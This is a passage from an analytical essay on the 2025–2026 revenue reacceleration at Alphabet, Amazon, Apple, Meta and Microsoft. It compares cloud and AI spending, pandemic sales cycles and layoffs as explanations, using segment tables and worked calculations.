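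Alphabet grew 24% in Q2 2026 and 25% in Q3, but Google Cloud replaced Google Services as the larger source of that growth. In Q2, Cloud grew 82% to $24.8 billion and Services, which covers advertising, subscriptions and devices, grew 15% to $94.5 billion (StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026)). Services therefore added about $12.3 billion (94.5 − 94.5 ÷ 1.15) and Cloud about $11.2 billion (24.8 − 24.8 ÷ 1.82). In Q3, Services added $9.3 billion and Cloud $15.6 billion.

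Search supplied most of Alphabet's advertising increase. Search revenue rose by $6.8 billion, from $56.57 billion (investingLive, *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue*, 2025) to $63.35 billion. YouTube advertising grew 9% (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026), or about $0.9 billion. Advertising on partner websites added almost nothing.

Apple's iPhone revenue rose from $49.0 billion to $57.6 billion, according to Fagioli (2026), *Apple just made $30.7 billion in profit*. The iPhone 18 Pro was on sale for only nine days of the quarter, but Apple launched the previous year's models at about the same point in September 2025, so the launch date does not explain the increase. Mac revenue grew faster, at 23.7% (Snell (2026), *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results*), but the Mac is a much smaller business and added only a quarter as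 much revenue as the iPhone. Voorhees (2026), *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*, expects that a new laptop, the MacBook Neo, was responsible for the Mac's growth.

The table does not split Meta's revenue because advertising was about 98% of it in Q3 2025 ($50.1 billion of $51.2 billion, a provisional figure). Even if the remaining $1.2 billion had doubled, advertising would still have supplied $12.2 billion of the $13.4 billion increase, or 91%.

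### The five companies together

The three cloud businesses added $39.29 billion (15.55 + 12.98 + 10.76) of the combined $86.9 billion increase. Alphabet's advertising and all of Meta's revenue added another $21.2 billion, or 24% of the increase. The iPhone and Amazon's businesses outside AWS each added about 10%.

Revenue outside the three clouds grew 10.7% from a year earlier, from $443.34 billion to $490.98 billion. This growth was respectable for businesses of that size and accounted for most of the dollar increase in the five companies' revenue.

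A shift in the timing of Prime Day lowered this rate. Removing the estimated $6.2 billion of shifted sales from the year-earlier quarter raises non-cloud growth to 12.3% (490.98 ÷ 437.14) and lowers the cloud businesses' share of the combined increase from 45% to 42% (39.3 ÷ 93.1).

The correction matters far more for Amazon alone. It lowers AWS's share of the company's growth from 60% to 47% (13.0 ÷ 27.9) and raises growth in everything else Amazon sells from the reported 6% to an underlying rate of about 11%.

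### The recovery and the reacceleration compared

The next table shows the same calculation for earlier third quarters. Each line's contribution is its revenue increase divided by the five companies' combined revenue a year earlier, so the contributions add up to total growth.

| Contribution to the five companies' growth (points) | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without Prime Day shift |
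|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, AWS and Azure | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Alphabet's advertising and all of Meta | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Amazon outside AWS | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Apple | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft outside Azure | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rest of Alphabet | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total growth** | **9.8** | **12.1** | **14.7** | **16.9** | **18.3** |
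| Clouds' share of the increase | 19% | 23% | 24% | 45% | 42% |
| Growth of cloud revenue | 18% | 26% | 29% | 56% | 56% |
| Growth of all other revenue | 8.9% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

*The first three columns are provisional, because they depend on revenue from before Q3 2025 that still needs checking against company filings.*

Azure is the least certain part of the earlier columns, because Microsoft published its growth rates in those years but not its quarterly revenue in dollars. The estimates start from $22.4 billion in Q3 2025 and work backwards using provisional annual growth rates of 40%, 33% and 29%, which gives $16.0 billion for Q3 2024, $12.0 billion for Q3 2023 and $9.3 billion for Q3 2022. Microsoft also narrowed its definition of Azure in 2024, so the 2023 estimate mixes two definitions. The error is probably too small to matter here, because $1 billion more or less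 of Azure growth in Q3 2024 would change the clouds' share by only two percentage points. Alphabet's figures for that quarter are more certain, since FXStreet's *Alphabet sees 35% increase in cloud revenue in Q3 as stock soars* (2024) also reports that total revenue rose 15% to $88.3 billion.

Cloud computing contributed little to the recovery in growth. At the low point in Q4 2022, when the five companies' revenue grew about 1%, cloud computing contributed roughly 1.8 points ($7.8 billion ÷ $422 billion, both provisional) and revenue from everything else shrank slightly. By Q3 2023 total growth was almost 10%, but the cloud contribution had hardly changed. By Q3 2024 it had risen to 2.8 points, so cloud computing supplied about one point of the 11-point rise in total growth since Q4 2022. Most of the rest came from advertising and Apple, which both went from shrinking to growing, helped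 by the end of the currency drag described earlier. Apple's contribution rose by about three points, from roughly −1.6 to 1.4.

In the reacceleration, by contrast, the clouds supplied all of the added growth on reported figures. Total growth rose 4.8 points between Q3 2024 and Q3 2026, from 12.1% to 16.9%, and the clouds' contribution rose by the same amount, from 2.8 to 7.6 points. Without the Prime Day shift, total growth rose 6.2 points, and the clouds supplied 4.9 of them, or nearly 80%.

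This is a stronger result than the 45% share of growth, because a business can supply a lot of growth every year without making growth any faster. Amazon outside AWS contributed 2.9 points of growth in Q3 2024 and the same amount in Q3 2026, after adjusting the latter for Prime Day, so it added nothing to the acceleration.

The cloud businesses contribute more to growth than before mainly because they are growing faster. Their share of the five companies' revenue also rose, from 10.9% in Q3 2023 to 13.7% in Q3 2025, but this had a smaller effect. Had they grown 26% in Q3 2026, as they did in Q3 2024, their contribution would have risen only to 3.6 points (13.7% × 26%).

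Outside cloud computing, advertising and Apple each added about one percentage point more to the five companies' growth in Q3 2026 than in Q3 2024. Advertising's whole increase came by Q3 2025, while Apple's contribution kept rising after that. Microsoft's other businesses contributed less, mostly because the Activision purchase added about half a point in Q3 2024 ($2 billion ÷ $400 billion) and nothing in Q3 2026.

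The broad recovery seems to fit the cyclical explanation, and the concentrated reacceleration the AI-spending one. Apple doesn't fit the AI-spending pattern, because its growth also rose even though it has no large cloud business.

### What the calculation leaves open

Cloud revenue includes both AI services and the ordinary storage, databases and computing power that customers were renting long before 2023. According to StorageNewsletter, AI infrastructure and AI software for businesses led Google Cloud's growth in Q2 2026, but its summary includes no dollar figure for either. Amazon reported that large companies were spending nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but did not state the amount.

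If the cloud businesses had kept growing at 18%, their rate in Q3 2023, they would have added about $13 billion in Q3 2026 instead of $39 billion, and the five companies' total growth would have been about 12% instead of 17%. This rough comparison leaves $26 billion that needs a new explanation. Some of it may have nothing to do with AI, since 2023 was a weak year for cloud computing and growth could have risen anyway.

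Cloud's share of the growth also depends on what counts as cloud. Google Cloud includes Workspace, Google's office software, whereas Azure excludes Microsoft 365. Microsoft reported that its broader "Microsoft Cloud" category, which includes business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, grew 30% to $63.9 billion. That increase of about $14.7 billion is slightly larger than the increase in Microsoft's total revenue. Using this category instead of Azure raises cloud's share of the five companies' combined revenue increase from 45% to 50%, but the growth rate of all other revenue hardly changes, at 10.5%.

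Company segments are even less useful. In 2026 Microsoft regrouped its business into two segments, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". Agents and Infra includes Azure, Microsoft 365 and other products, and accounts for 83% of revenue (76.8 ÷ 92.3). Its 25% growth combines Azure's 48% growth with the much slower growth of office software, and the segment has no direct equivalent among those Microsoft used in 2023 and 2024. For these reasons, the calculation uses Azure.

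AI may also have raised or lowered revenue outside the cloud businesses. Alphabet's chief executive said that AI investments were driving growth in search queries, which was at its fastest in five years (Xinhua). Yet search revenue growth slowed from 19% in Q1 2026 to 17% in Q2 and 12% in Q3, and Gerut quotes a fund manager, David Wagner, on investors' fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise". Counting all advertising as non-AI revenue is therefore a simplification, since AI could be increasing advertising revenue at Meta and reducing it at Google.

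Some of the combined revenue is also counted twice. Amazon named Meta among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements, so part of what Meta earns from advertisers will appear again as AWS revenue. Alphabet's payments to partners that bring it traffic rose from $14.9 billion to $16.4 billion, and Apple, a longtime recipient, records its share as Services revenue. Neither company publishes enough detail to remove the overlap.

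Finally, a product's or region's contribution to growth does not explain why its sales grew. The iPhone supplied 72% of Apple's $12.0 billion increase. When the same increase is divided by region, the Americas supplied 37% (Voorhees) and Greater China about 25% (from $14.5 billion to $17.5 billion, in Fagioli's figures). An extra iPhone sold in Shanghai counts towards both the iPhone's 72% and China's 25%. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether the buyer wanted a new feature, had an old phone that was wearing out, or had more money to spend.

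## The case for ordinary cycles

The pandemic set off sales cycles in online shopping, cloud spending, computers and phones. Together they can explain most of the recovery of 2023 and 2024. They explain much less of the faster growth after 2024, because most of them had ended before it began.

### How early purchases produce a boom and a slump

A shop normally sells 100 desks a year. In year 2 people start working from home, and 20 customers who would have bought a desk in year 3 buy it a year early.

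| Year | Sales without the shift | Sales with the shift | Growth with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | −33% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | +25% |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The shop sells 500 desks either way. Customers want no more desks in year 4 than they did in year 1, even though growth of 25% looks like a strong recovery.

People can also change a habit early. Suppose 20 new customers, who would have found the shop by year 5 anyway, find it in year 2 and keep coming back. Sales jump to 120 and stay there until year 5. Growth still falls to zero after the boom, but sales never drop below the path they would have followed without it.

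### Online shopping

The US Census Bureau measures the online share of retail sales every quarter, which makes online shopping the easiest of these cycles to test.

| Quarter | Online share of US retail sales | Share if it had kept rising 0.9 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 11.3%* | 11.3% |
| Q2 2020 | 16%* | 11.8% |
| Q4 2022 | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Q4 2023 | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Q1 2025 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
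| Q4 2025 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 17.1% | 17.2% |

*An asterisk marks a provisional figure. The pre-pandemic rise of 0.9 points a year is also provisional. Later revisions have changed some of these shares.*

The 2022 and 2023 shares are from FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Those for 2025 and 2026 are from the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) and an earlier table in the same series.

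The share jumped by almost five points in half a year, fell part of the way back, and then rose slowly until the old trend line reached it in about 2025. The exact match is partly luck, since a trend of one point a year would have reached 17.3% by the end of 2025. But the share never fell clearly below the old line in the years after the boom. Shoppers seem mostly to have changed their habits a few years early, which is a milder form of pulled-forward demand than the desk example.

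Amazon's own sales of goods online followed the same course. They rose 40% in 2020, from $141 billion to $197 billion, and fell about 1% in 2022, to $220 billion. In 2023 they were $232 billion. Growth of 12% to 14% a year from 2019 would have produced $222 billion to $238 billion, so the pandemic had left almost no lasting mark on the level of sales. (All of these figures are provisional.)

Amazon expanded to meet demand during the boom. It invested in sorting centres and delivery stations as well as data centres, The Information reported at the time, and it roughly doubled its delivery network in two years. When growth stopped, the company had more space than it could use. In April 2022 it provisionally estimated that overcapacity was adding about $2 billion to its quarterly costs compared with a year earlier. Spare warehouses also help profits rebound quickly, because the company can handle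 later sales without building more. Some of Amazon's margin recovery in 2023 therefore did not depend on reorganisation.

Online sales growth has since picked up again. Annual growth was 5.1% in Q3 2025 (FRED, *E-Commerce Retail Sales*), then 9.8% in Q1 2026 and 12.2% in Q2, according to the Census Bureau. It slowed to 10.4% in Q3, when 17.9% of retail sales were online (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter*). Online shops accounted for almost a third of that quarter's growth in retail sales (PYMNTS 2026, *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth*).

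That 17.9% is not comparable with the figures in the table, because the bureau revised its estimates in September 2026. The revision barely changed the estimate of online sales for Q2, from $340.2 billion to $341.8 billion (EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026)), so it must mostly have lowered the estimate of total retail sales. In the year to Q3, total sales grew 5.6% and online sales grew 10.4%, which implies a revised share of 17.1% a year earlier (17.9 × 1.056 ÷ 1.104). The share rose by 0.8 points in a year, close to its pace before the pandemic.

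A cycle would produce this pattern of slow gains while the old trend catches up, followed by normal gains. The timing also fits the reacceleration. But Nordqvist notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation, so higher prices may account for some of the growth. Amazon also gained little from this growth. Its revenue outside AWS grew about 12% in Q3 2025 (provisional) and about 11% in Q3 2026, after correcting for Prime Day.

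### Cloud bills

Businesses moved to the cloud in a hurry during the pandemic and often rented more capacity than they needed. In 2022, as the economy weakened, they began to switch off idle servers, delete old data and move work to cheaper machines. The industry calls this **optimisation**.

Suppose a customer pays $100 a month and its computing needs grow 20% a year. In the second year it also eliminates waste equal to 15% of its bill, so it pays $102 a month ($120 × 0.85). In the third year it has no waste left to cut, and the bill rises 20% to $122.40. The cloud company's revenue growth from this customer goes from 20% to 2% and back to 20%, although the customer's needs grew at the same rate throughout.

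Amazon's statements date the cycle fairly closely.

| Quarter | AWS growth | What Amazon told investors about the period |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 37% | – |
| Q3 2022 | 27% | Customers began cutting bills in the middle of the quarter |
| Q4 2022 | 20% | Cuts would continue for at least two more quarters |
| Q2 2023 | 12% | Growth was stabilising as customers turned to new projects |
| Q1 2024 | 17% | Customers had finished most of their cuts |
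| Q3 2024 | 19% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 20% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 39% | Fastest growth in nearly five years |

*Growth rates before Q3 2025 and the statements about 2022 to 2024 are provisional.*

Microsoft's chief executive gave a similar account in January 2023, saying that customers who had sped up their spending during the pandemic were now optimising it. The cycle therefore ran from mid-2022 to about early 2024.

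The end of the cuts can explain why AWS growth rose from 12% to about 19%. It explains the rise from 20% to 39% poorly, because growth had stayed between 17% and 20% for seven quarters after the cuts were mostly over, and nothing in the optimisation cycle would make customers wait until late 2025 to increase their spending.

A defender of the cyclical view could argue that AWS's 39% growth is only a return to its rate in late 2021. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) describes it as the fastest rate in nearly five years, not as a record. But AWS is now more than twice as large, so a return to normal percentage growth would still need explaining. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $5 billion over the year to Q4 2021 (provisional) and by $13 billion over the year to Q3 2026.

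### Computers and phones

Durable goods can produce a second boom when they wear out. In the desk example, if the 20 early desks last five years, their owners all return to replace them in year 7, and the shop's sales jump again.

Computer makers had a very large first wave, shipping about 350 million PCs in 2021, but shipments fell to about 260 million in 2023 (both figures provisional). Microsoft, which earns a licence fee on most new PCs, reported that Windows revenue from PC makers fell 39% in Q4 2022 (also provisional). The second wave should have arrived around 2025, as the PCs from the first wave aged, and Microsoft strengthened it by ending free support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

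That wave had passed by Q3 2026. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences to PC makers and from devices fell 22%, according to Xinhua. Some of the fall is probably a base effect, because many owners had replaced their PCs just before the Windows 10 deadline. Expensive memory chips may also have put buyers off, and Microsoft's figures do not separate the two causes. If this business had revenue of about $4.3 billion a year earlier (a provisional figure), the fall reduced Microsoft's revenue by about $0.9 billion and its growth by 1.2 percentage points. Microsoft's total revenue still grew 19%, so its growth picked up again despite the PC cycle.

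Apple's computers did far better in the same quarter, with Mac revenue up 24%. Apple sold more Macs in fiscal 2026 than in any other fiscal year (MacDailyNews, 2026). Yet Mac revenue was still below its pandemic peak, according to Snell, quoted in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026).

The iPhone fits the replacement pattern best. Its revenue rose 39% in fiscal 2021, to $192 billion (provisional), and then hardly moved for three years. It was $201.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and $209.6 billion in fiscal 2025 (PhoneArena). Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, then counts four quarters of growth at about 20%, which implies about $250 billion in fiscal 2026. By then, people who had bought in 2021 had five-year-old phones. MacDailyNews reports that Apple had its best fiscal year ever for upgraders, meaning customers who replace one iPhone with another.

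Snell points out that Apple raised many of its prices in 2026 and no longer publishes unit sales, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth came from selling more phones.

### Apple as the comparison case

Apple's revenue fell from $394 billion in fiscal 2022 to $383 billion in fiscal 2023 (both provisional). It recovered to $416 billion in fiscal 2025 (Apple (2025)), then grew 15% to $479 billion in fiscal 2026, about the same rate as Amazon's over the same twelve months.

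Apple did this without a comparable increase in capital spending. Its capex was $12.72 billion in fiscal 2025 (MacDailyNews, 2025), or 3% of revenue (12.72 ÷ 416). Amazon's was 18% of revenue in 2025 (128 ÷ 716.9), and Meta's, which includes finance-lease payments, was 36% (72.2 ÷ 201.0). Apple's capex fell in Q4 2025, while the other four companies all spent record sums (Molla, *Apple is the only Big Tech company whose capex declined last quarter*).

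Apple shows that a very large technology company can go from shrinking to growing 15% a year without building AI data centres on its rivals' scale. Its growth also looks cyclical when measured from one iPhone boom to the next. Revenue rose from $365.8 billion in fiscal 2021 (a provisional figure) to $479 billion in fiscal 2026, or only 5.5% a year. The acceleration came from devices. Services, the part of Apple least tied to replacement cycles, grew almost 10% in Q3 2026, which Snell describes as its slowest rate in three years.

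There are good objections to using Apple this way. Apple sells different products, so a wave of phone replacements cannot show that Alphabet would have sold more cloud computing without new data centres. Apple also recovered much later than the other four, so the companies did not share a single upswing. The comparison is better evidence for several separate cycles than for one general cycle.

Another objection is that AI features may have persuaded people to upgrade. The timing makes this less likely for the iPhone. Its four strong quarters began in late 2025, and Apple was still presenting its "all-new Siri AI" as part of the line-up for the 2026 holiday season. Apple defers part of each phone's price to cover bundled services, and Snell quotes its finance chief as saying that those deferrals will include Siri AI only from the December 2026 quarter. AI is harder to rule out for the Mac,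 because Apple's chief executive told investors that the Mac was having an AI moment of its own. New designs may also have encouraged upgrades, but a popular new phone is an ordinary part of Apple's business and can be explained without AI spending.

Apple uses AI despite its low capex. Its finance chief said it uses a mix of its own computing capacity and other companies', and rent counts as an operating expense rather than capex. Yu and colleagues find the same separation between AI use and capex across the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. They had a language model score how deeply each company used AI, from 1 to 5, based on its annual reports for 2016 to 2025, then tested whether a company's capex rose as a share of revenue when its score did.

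Outside the technology sector, deeper AI use mostly did not come with higher capex. Capex as a share of revenue was 1.5 percentage points lower at companies with the deepest AI use than at those with the lowest AI-use score, but the standard error was 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that most companies rent their AI and only a few build it. Apple is therefore a more useful comparison for studying heavy AI capex than for studying AI itself.

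### The pre-pandemic trend

In a pure cycle, revenue only catches up with its old path. Testing this requires an estimate of where that path would have led.

The five companies' combined revenue rose from about $523 billion in 2015 (provisional) to $915 billion in 2019, or 15.0% a year. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, but nobody knows by how much, so the test uses two assumptions. With mild slowing, the growth rate halves each time revenue quadruples. With strong slowing, it halves each time revenue doubles, which is equivalent to adding a fixed $137 billion (15% of $915 billion) every year. The last column assumes no slowing.

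| Actual revenue compared with the path | Mild slowing | Strong slowing | No slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +17% | +18% | +16% |
| 2022 | +11% | +13% | +8% |
| 2023 | +7% | +11% | +2% |
| 2024 | +6% | +13% | −2% |
| 2025 | +9% | +19% | −3% |
| Q3 2026 | +17% | +30% | 0% |

*With mild slowing, for example, revenue in Q3 2026 would have been 2.28 times its Q3 2019 level of about $225 billion, or $513 billion. Actual revenue was $600.9 billion.*

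If the path assumes either kind of slowing, revenue never fell below it and has moved further above it since 2024, which a cycle would not do. But if the path assumes no slowing, the reacceleration needs no special cause.

Some slowing is much more likely than none. Meta's annual growth had already fallen from 54% in 2016 to 27% in 2019, and Amazon's from 27% to 20% (the 2016 rates are provisional). The 15% average also includes revenue that Amazon and Microsoft gained by buying Whole Foods and LinkedIn.

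Inflation makes the result less clear. US consumer prices rose about 26% between 2019 and 2025, against 13% if they had risen 2% a year (both figures are provisional). If the companies' own prices rose in line with consumer prices, their expected 2025 revenue would be about 12% higher. Revenue would then be 2% or 3% below the mild-slowing path instead of 9% above it, so a small cyclical catch-up is possible. But revenue grew 16.9% in the year to Q3 2026, while the mild path rose 10.4%. Catching up could explain at most two or three points of that 6.5-point difference.

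### How much of the growth cycles explain

The next table divides the rise in the five companies' combined growth rate among the businesses that supplied it.

| Change in contribution to total growth (points) | Recovery, Q4 2022 to Q3 2024 | Reacceleration, Q3 2024 to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Google Cloud, AWS and Azure | +1.0 | +4.9 |
| Amazon outside AWS | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft outside Azure | +1.6 | −0.5 |
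| Alphabet's advertising and all of Meta | +4.1 | +1.0 |
| Rest of Alphabet | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **+11.0** | **+6.2** |

*The recovery column is provisional. The reacceleration column leaves out the Prime Day shift.*

Cycles can account for about six to ten of the 11 points in the recovery. The lower figure includes Apple, the cloud businesses, and the other businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, excluding the half point that came from buying Activision. The higher figure adds advertising, which had its own slump in 2022 but may have recovered partly for reasons other than the cycle. Both figures include the end of the currency drag, which may have contributed as much as all the changes in demand combined.

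Ordinary cycles could explain one to two of the 6.2 percentage points by which growth sped up. Apple contributed one point, which fits a replacement cycle, and advertising contributed another, which might also be cyclical. Cloud businesses contributed almost all the rest, and their growth sped up sharply more than a year after customers had finished cutting their cloud bills.

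## The case for restructuring

Restructuring explains a good part of the rise in profits since 2022, but little of the faster revenue growth. Meta made the deepest cuts, so it is the best place to look for effects on both.

### What the companies cut

Every company except Apple announced large layoffs in the winter of 2022–23. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made more in 2025 or 2026.

| Date | Company | Jobs cut |
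|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Meta | about 11,000 |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Amazon | 27,000* |
| January 2023 | Alphabet | 12,000* |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | 10,000* |
| March 2023 | Meta | 10,000* |
| May and July 2025 | Microsoft | about 15,000* |
| October 2025 to early 2026 | Amazon | about 30,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta | about 8,000 |
| October and December 2026 | Amazon | fewer than 1,000 each time |

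*An asterisk marks a provisional figure.*

Amazon's 30,000 job cuts came in rounds of 14,000 and 16,000, according to *Amazon cuts hundreds more jobs* (Mark, 2026). The 27,000 and 30,000 cuts in the table add up to the 57,000 reported in *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026). The October 2026 round fell mainly on the stores division (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*), and the December round on Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*).

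Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency", and the cuts went beyond layoffs. Meta recorded $4.2 billion of restructuring charges in Q4 2022: $1.9 billion for offices it no longer wanted, $1.3 billion for data centre assets and $1.0 billion for severance and other staff costs (Meta, 2023). It cancelled several data centre projects and switched to a cheaper design that could run both AI and other work. Its capex then fell 12% in 2023, to $28.1 billion.

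Amazon reorganised its deliveries. In 2023 it divided its US network into eight regions, each stocking most of what local customers order, so that parcels travel shorter distances. The share of orders filled from within the customer's region rose from 62% to 76%. Amazon's North American business went from an operating loss of $2.8 billion in 2022 to a profit of $14.9 billion in 2023, helped by the filling of spare warehouses, while its sales growth slipped from 13% to 12%. (All the figures in this paragraph are provisional.)

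### How lower costs could raise revenue

Cutting jobs at Harbour, the invented company, raises profit at once but raises revenue only if it changes what Harbour sells. With fewer managers, Harbour might launch a service sooner. It could also move an engineer from a product that sells poorly to one with a waiting list, or spend the savings on its fastest-growing business. These changes take time, and Harbour may instead lose employees who kept its customers happy.

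Amazon's delivery regions could plausibly have contributed to its faster growth, because people may order more when parcels arrive sooner. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, credited "broader selection and speedier delivery" with winning retail market share in Q3 2026 (Amazon).

Companies and investors often cite revenue per employee as evidence that a restructuring worked. The figure comes from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

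Revenue = employees × revenue per employee

Suppose Harbour has two employees and lets one go without losing a customer. Revenue per employee doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, but total revenue is still $100,000. Replacing employees with contractors has the same effect on the ratio.

Meta's revenue per employee rose 49% in 2023, from $1.35 million to $2.00 million. Headcount fell 22%, from 86,482 to 67,317, which alone would have raised revenue per employee by 28%. The starting headcount still included most of the 11,000 people Meta had laid off in November 2022. Nearly all of them had left by the end of March 2023, when Meta (2023) counted 77,114 employees. Using that figure as the starting headcount reduces the rise in revenue per employee to 33%.

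### Meta from 2021 to 2024

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 117.9 | 116.6 | 134.9 | 164.5 |
| Costs ($ billion) | 71.2 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Operating profit ($ billion) | 46.8 | 28.9 | 46.8 | 69.4 |
| Operating margin | 39.6% | 24.8% | 34.7% | 42.2% |
| Employees at year end | about 72,000 | 86,482 | 67,317 | 74,067 |
| Revenue per employee ($ million) | 1.64 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.22 |

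*The 2021 headcount is calculated from the 20% increase that Meta reported for 2022.*

Meta's annual costs kept rising, by 23% in 2022, 1% in 2023 (Meta (2024)) and 8% in 2024 (Meta (2025)), but the restructuring stopped them from growing with revenue. A rough measure of the savings is the gap between Meta's actual 2023 costs and its earlier forecast of $94 billion to $100 billion. Actual costs were about $9 billion below the middle of that range, a difference equal to half of that year's $17.8 billion rise in operating profit. The savings could be larger, because the forecast may already have allowed for the November layoffs.

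Operating profit rose by $40.4 billion between 2022 and 2024, partly because revenue grew and partly because operating margins widened.

| Source of the profit gain | Calculation | Gain ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue at the old margin | 24.8% × 47.9 | 11.9 | 29% |
| Higher margin on the old revenue | 17.4 points × 116.6 | 20.2 | 50% |
| Higher margin on the extra revenue | 17.4 points × 47.9 | 8.3 | 21% |
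| **Total** | 69.4 − 28.9 | **40.4** | **100%** |

*Calculated from unrounded figures.*

The $8.3 billion depended on both revenue growth and a higher margin. Splitting it equally between the two attributes 40% of the total profit gain to revenue growth and 60% to the higher margin.

That 60% overstates the contribution of restructuring. Profit in 2022 was unusually low because of $4.6 billion of restructuring charges, and profit in 2024 included a $1.55 billion benefit from lower expected legal losses. Without these items, the margin rose 12.5 points, from 28.8% to 41.2%. An ordinary recovery in sales would also have raised the margin. The margin in 2024 was only 2.5 points higher than in 2021, so most of the improvement reversed the decline in 2022.

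The timing makes it hard to credit Meta's layoffs with its revenue growth, even though the company ended 2024 with only about 3% more employees than in 2021 and 39% more revenue. Revenue growth turned positive in Q1 2023, when the people in the second round of layoffs were still on the payroll. In Q2 it reached 11%, while the operating margin was 29%, the same as a year earlier (both margins are provisional). Restructuring charges were holding the margin down, so the flat margin is only mild evidence against restructuring as the explanation. An advertising rebound was also lifting revenue at the time.

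The cuts of 2022 and 2023 are an even weaker explanation for the return to faster growth. Meta finished its layoffs by the end of 2023, almost two years before its growth picked up again, and had been hiring since.

### Research on layoffs and later performance

Published research gives little reason to expect layoffs to raise sales. *Financial Consequences of Employment-Change Decisions in Major U.S. Corporations* (Cascio, Young and Morris, 1997) examined 5,479 changes in employment at S&P 500 companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut jobs did not earn a significantly higher return on assets (profit as a percentage of the value of what a company owns) than their industry average. Companies that also restructured their assets, for example by selling or closing plants, did better than their industry average. Meta, which combined layoffs with office closures and cancelled data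 centres, is closer to this second group.

Guthrie and Datta (2008), in *Dumb and Dumber*, found that layoffs hurt later profitability most in growing, research-heavy industries, which is a fair description of large technology companies. Zorn and colleagues (2017), in *Cure or Curse*, compared 4,710 public companies and found that those that had made large job cuts were about twice as likely to go bankrupt. (The details of all three studies are provisional.)

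These studies have a selection problem, since companies in trouble cut more. If a company lays people off because it expects sales to fall by 10%, and sales do fall, the layoffs will appear in a simple comparison to have caused a fall that was coming anyway. Researchers can compare companies with similar earlier results, but they can't observe everything the managers knew. The bias can also make layoffs look helpful, because a company that cuts at the bottom of a slump, as Meta did, will often recover with or without the cuts.

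The studies also measure profit or survival, not sales, so they bear only indirectly on revenue growth.

Comparing the five companies is a cruder test but addresses the question more directly. If restructuring caused growth to pick up again, growth should have picked up most at the companies that made the deepest cuts.

| Company | Jobs cut in 2022–23, as a share of staff | Rise in revenue growth by Q3 2026 (points) |
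|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24% | 12 |
| Amazon | 8% of office staff | 2 |
| Alphabet | 6% | 10 |
| Microsoft | 5% | 5 |
| Apple | No large layoffs | 6 |

*The shares are provisional. The rise is measured from each company's best quarter in the recovery, with the corrections made earlier for Meta's base effect, Microsoft's acquisition and Prime Day.*

Meta fits the prediction, but Alphabet's growth sped up almost as much after far smaller cuts, and Apple's sped up more than Amazon's or Microsoft's without any cuts. Five companies are too few to settle whether restructuring raised growth, though a strong effect should be easier to see than this.

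### Amazon's record margin

Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9% in Q3 2026, up from 9.7% a year earlier. North American sales grew 6% and international sales 5%. After correcting for Prime Day, sales outside AWS grew about 11%, no faster than a year before. At first sight, this fits the simple version of the restructuring argument, which predicts higher margins and no extra growth.

Most of the higher margin has other causes, however.

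| Amazon's operating margin | Points |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 9.7 |
| AWS's larger share of sales | +1.4 |
| Charges that reduced profit in Q3 2025 | +2.4 |
| Everything else, including efficiency | +0.5 |
| **Q3 2026** | **13.9** |

*The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

AWS earned 39 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales in Q3 2026 (17.8 ÷ 46.0), compared with 8 cents for Amazon's North America segment (8.7 ÷ 112.9) and 4 cents for its International segment (1.6 ÷ 43.1). AWS's share of Amazon's sales rose from 18% a year earlier to 23%. If every segment had kept its year-earlier margin, that change alone would have raised Amazon's overall margin to 11.0%. The earlier Prime Day also raised the margin by moving low-margin retail sales into the previous quarter.

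The charges in Q3 2025 were a $2.5 billion legal settlement and $1.8 billion of severance (both provisional), together 2.4% of that quarter's revenue. The settlement was charged to the North American business, whose margin rose from 4.5% to 7.7%, or from about 6.9% if the settlement is excluded.

The remaining half point is worth about $1 billion a quarter. Efficiency gains may have been larger than that, because rising depreciation was reducing margins at the same time. But the gains did not make Amazon's retail sales grow faster.

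### Whether the cuts made room for AI

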